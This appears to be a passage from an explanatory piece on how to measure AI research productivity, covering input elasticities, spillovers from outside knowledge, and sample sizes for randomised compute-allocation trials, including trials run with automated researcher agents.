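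Detailed spending records, which Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish, would help separate purchases from spillovers. Suppose a laboratory increases its research staff by 10 per cent and its computing by 40 per cent, and makes discoveries 20 per cent faster. Using elasticities of 0.29 for people and 0.16 for computing, close to Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, the extra inputs explain about 9 percentage points of the increase. The remaining 11 could come from outside knowledge, from the laboratory's own better software, or from errors in the elasticities. If general productivity had grown by 1 per cent, crediting all 11 points to it would imply a phi of 11. Even with excellent records, researchers would therefore also need to compare groups that gained different amounts of outside knowledge.

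AI companies already divide computing between research teams, so they could measure its effect on output more reliably by assigning some of it by lottery and comparing the results. A rough calculation for this reference assumes an elasticity of output to computing of 0.2, a standard deviation in output between teams of about 50 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level. Doubling teams' computing would then raise their output by about 15 per cent, and detecting that increase would require about 200 teams in each group. Giving teams ten times as much computing would raise their output by about 58 per cent, and 20 teams in each group would be enough.

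Phi would be much harder to detect this way. With full transfer, a 1 per cent improvement in outside knowledge raises discovery by 1 per cent, and detecting that under the same assumptions would require almost 40,000 teams in each group. An experiment would therefore need a much larger difference in outside knowledge between the groups. For example, some teams might work with current software tools and scientific literature from outside AI, while others used only what was available 15 years earlier. Both groups would have the same chips and AI methods. The researcher would still need to know how much general productivity had grown over those 15 years, and to assume that the tools and literature fairly represented that growth.

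Automated researchers could make such a trial affordable, because a company can run the same AI agent thousands of times with different tools. But the agent would already have learned much of the outside literature during training, so removing its access to the library would not be enough. The company would have to train a separate agent on older material from other fields. It would also need to score every agent's discoveries against the same reference algorithm and at the same computing scale, since Gundlach and colleagues found that changing either can change the apparent rate of progress.

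All these trials compare teams, whereas phi describes a whole field. A tool's effect on a field can differ from its effect on a team because teams may duplicate or share discoveries. A researcher could allow for this by giving a new tool to every team in some areas of AI research and to none in others, but there are far fewer separate areas than teams.
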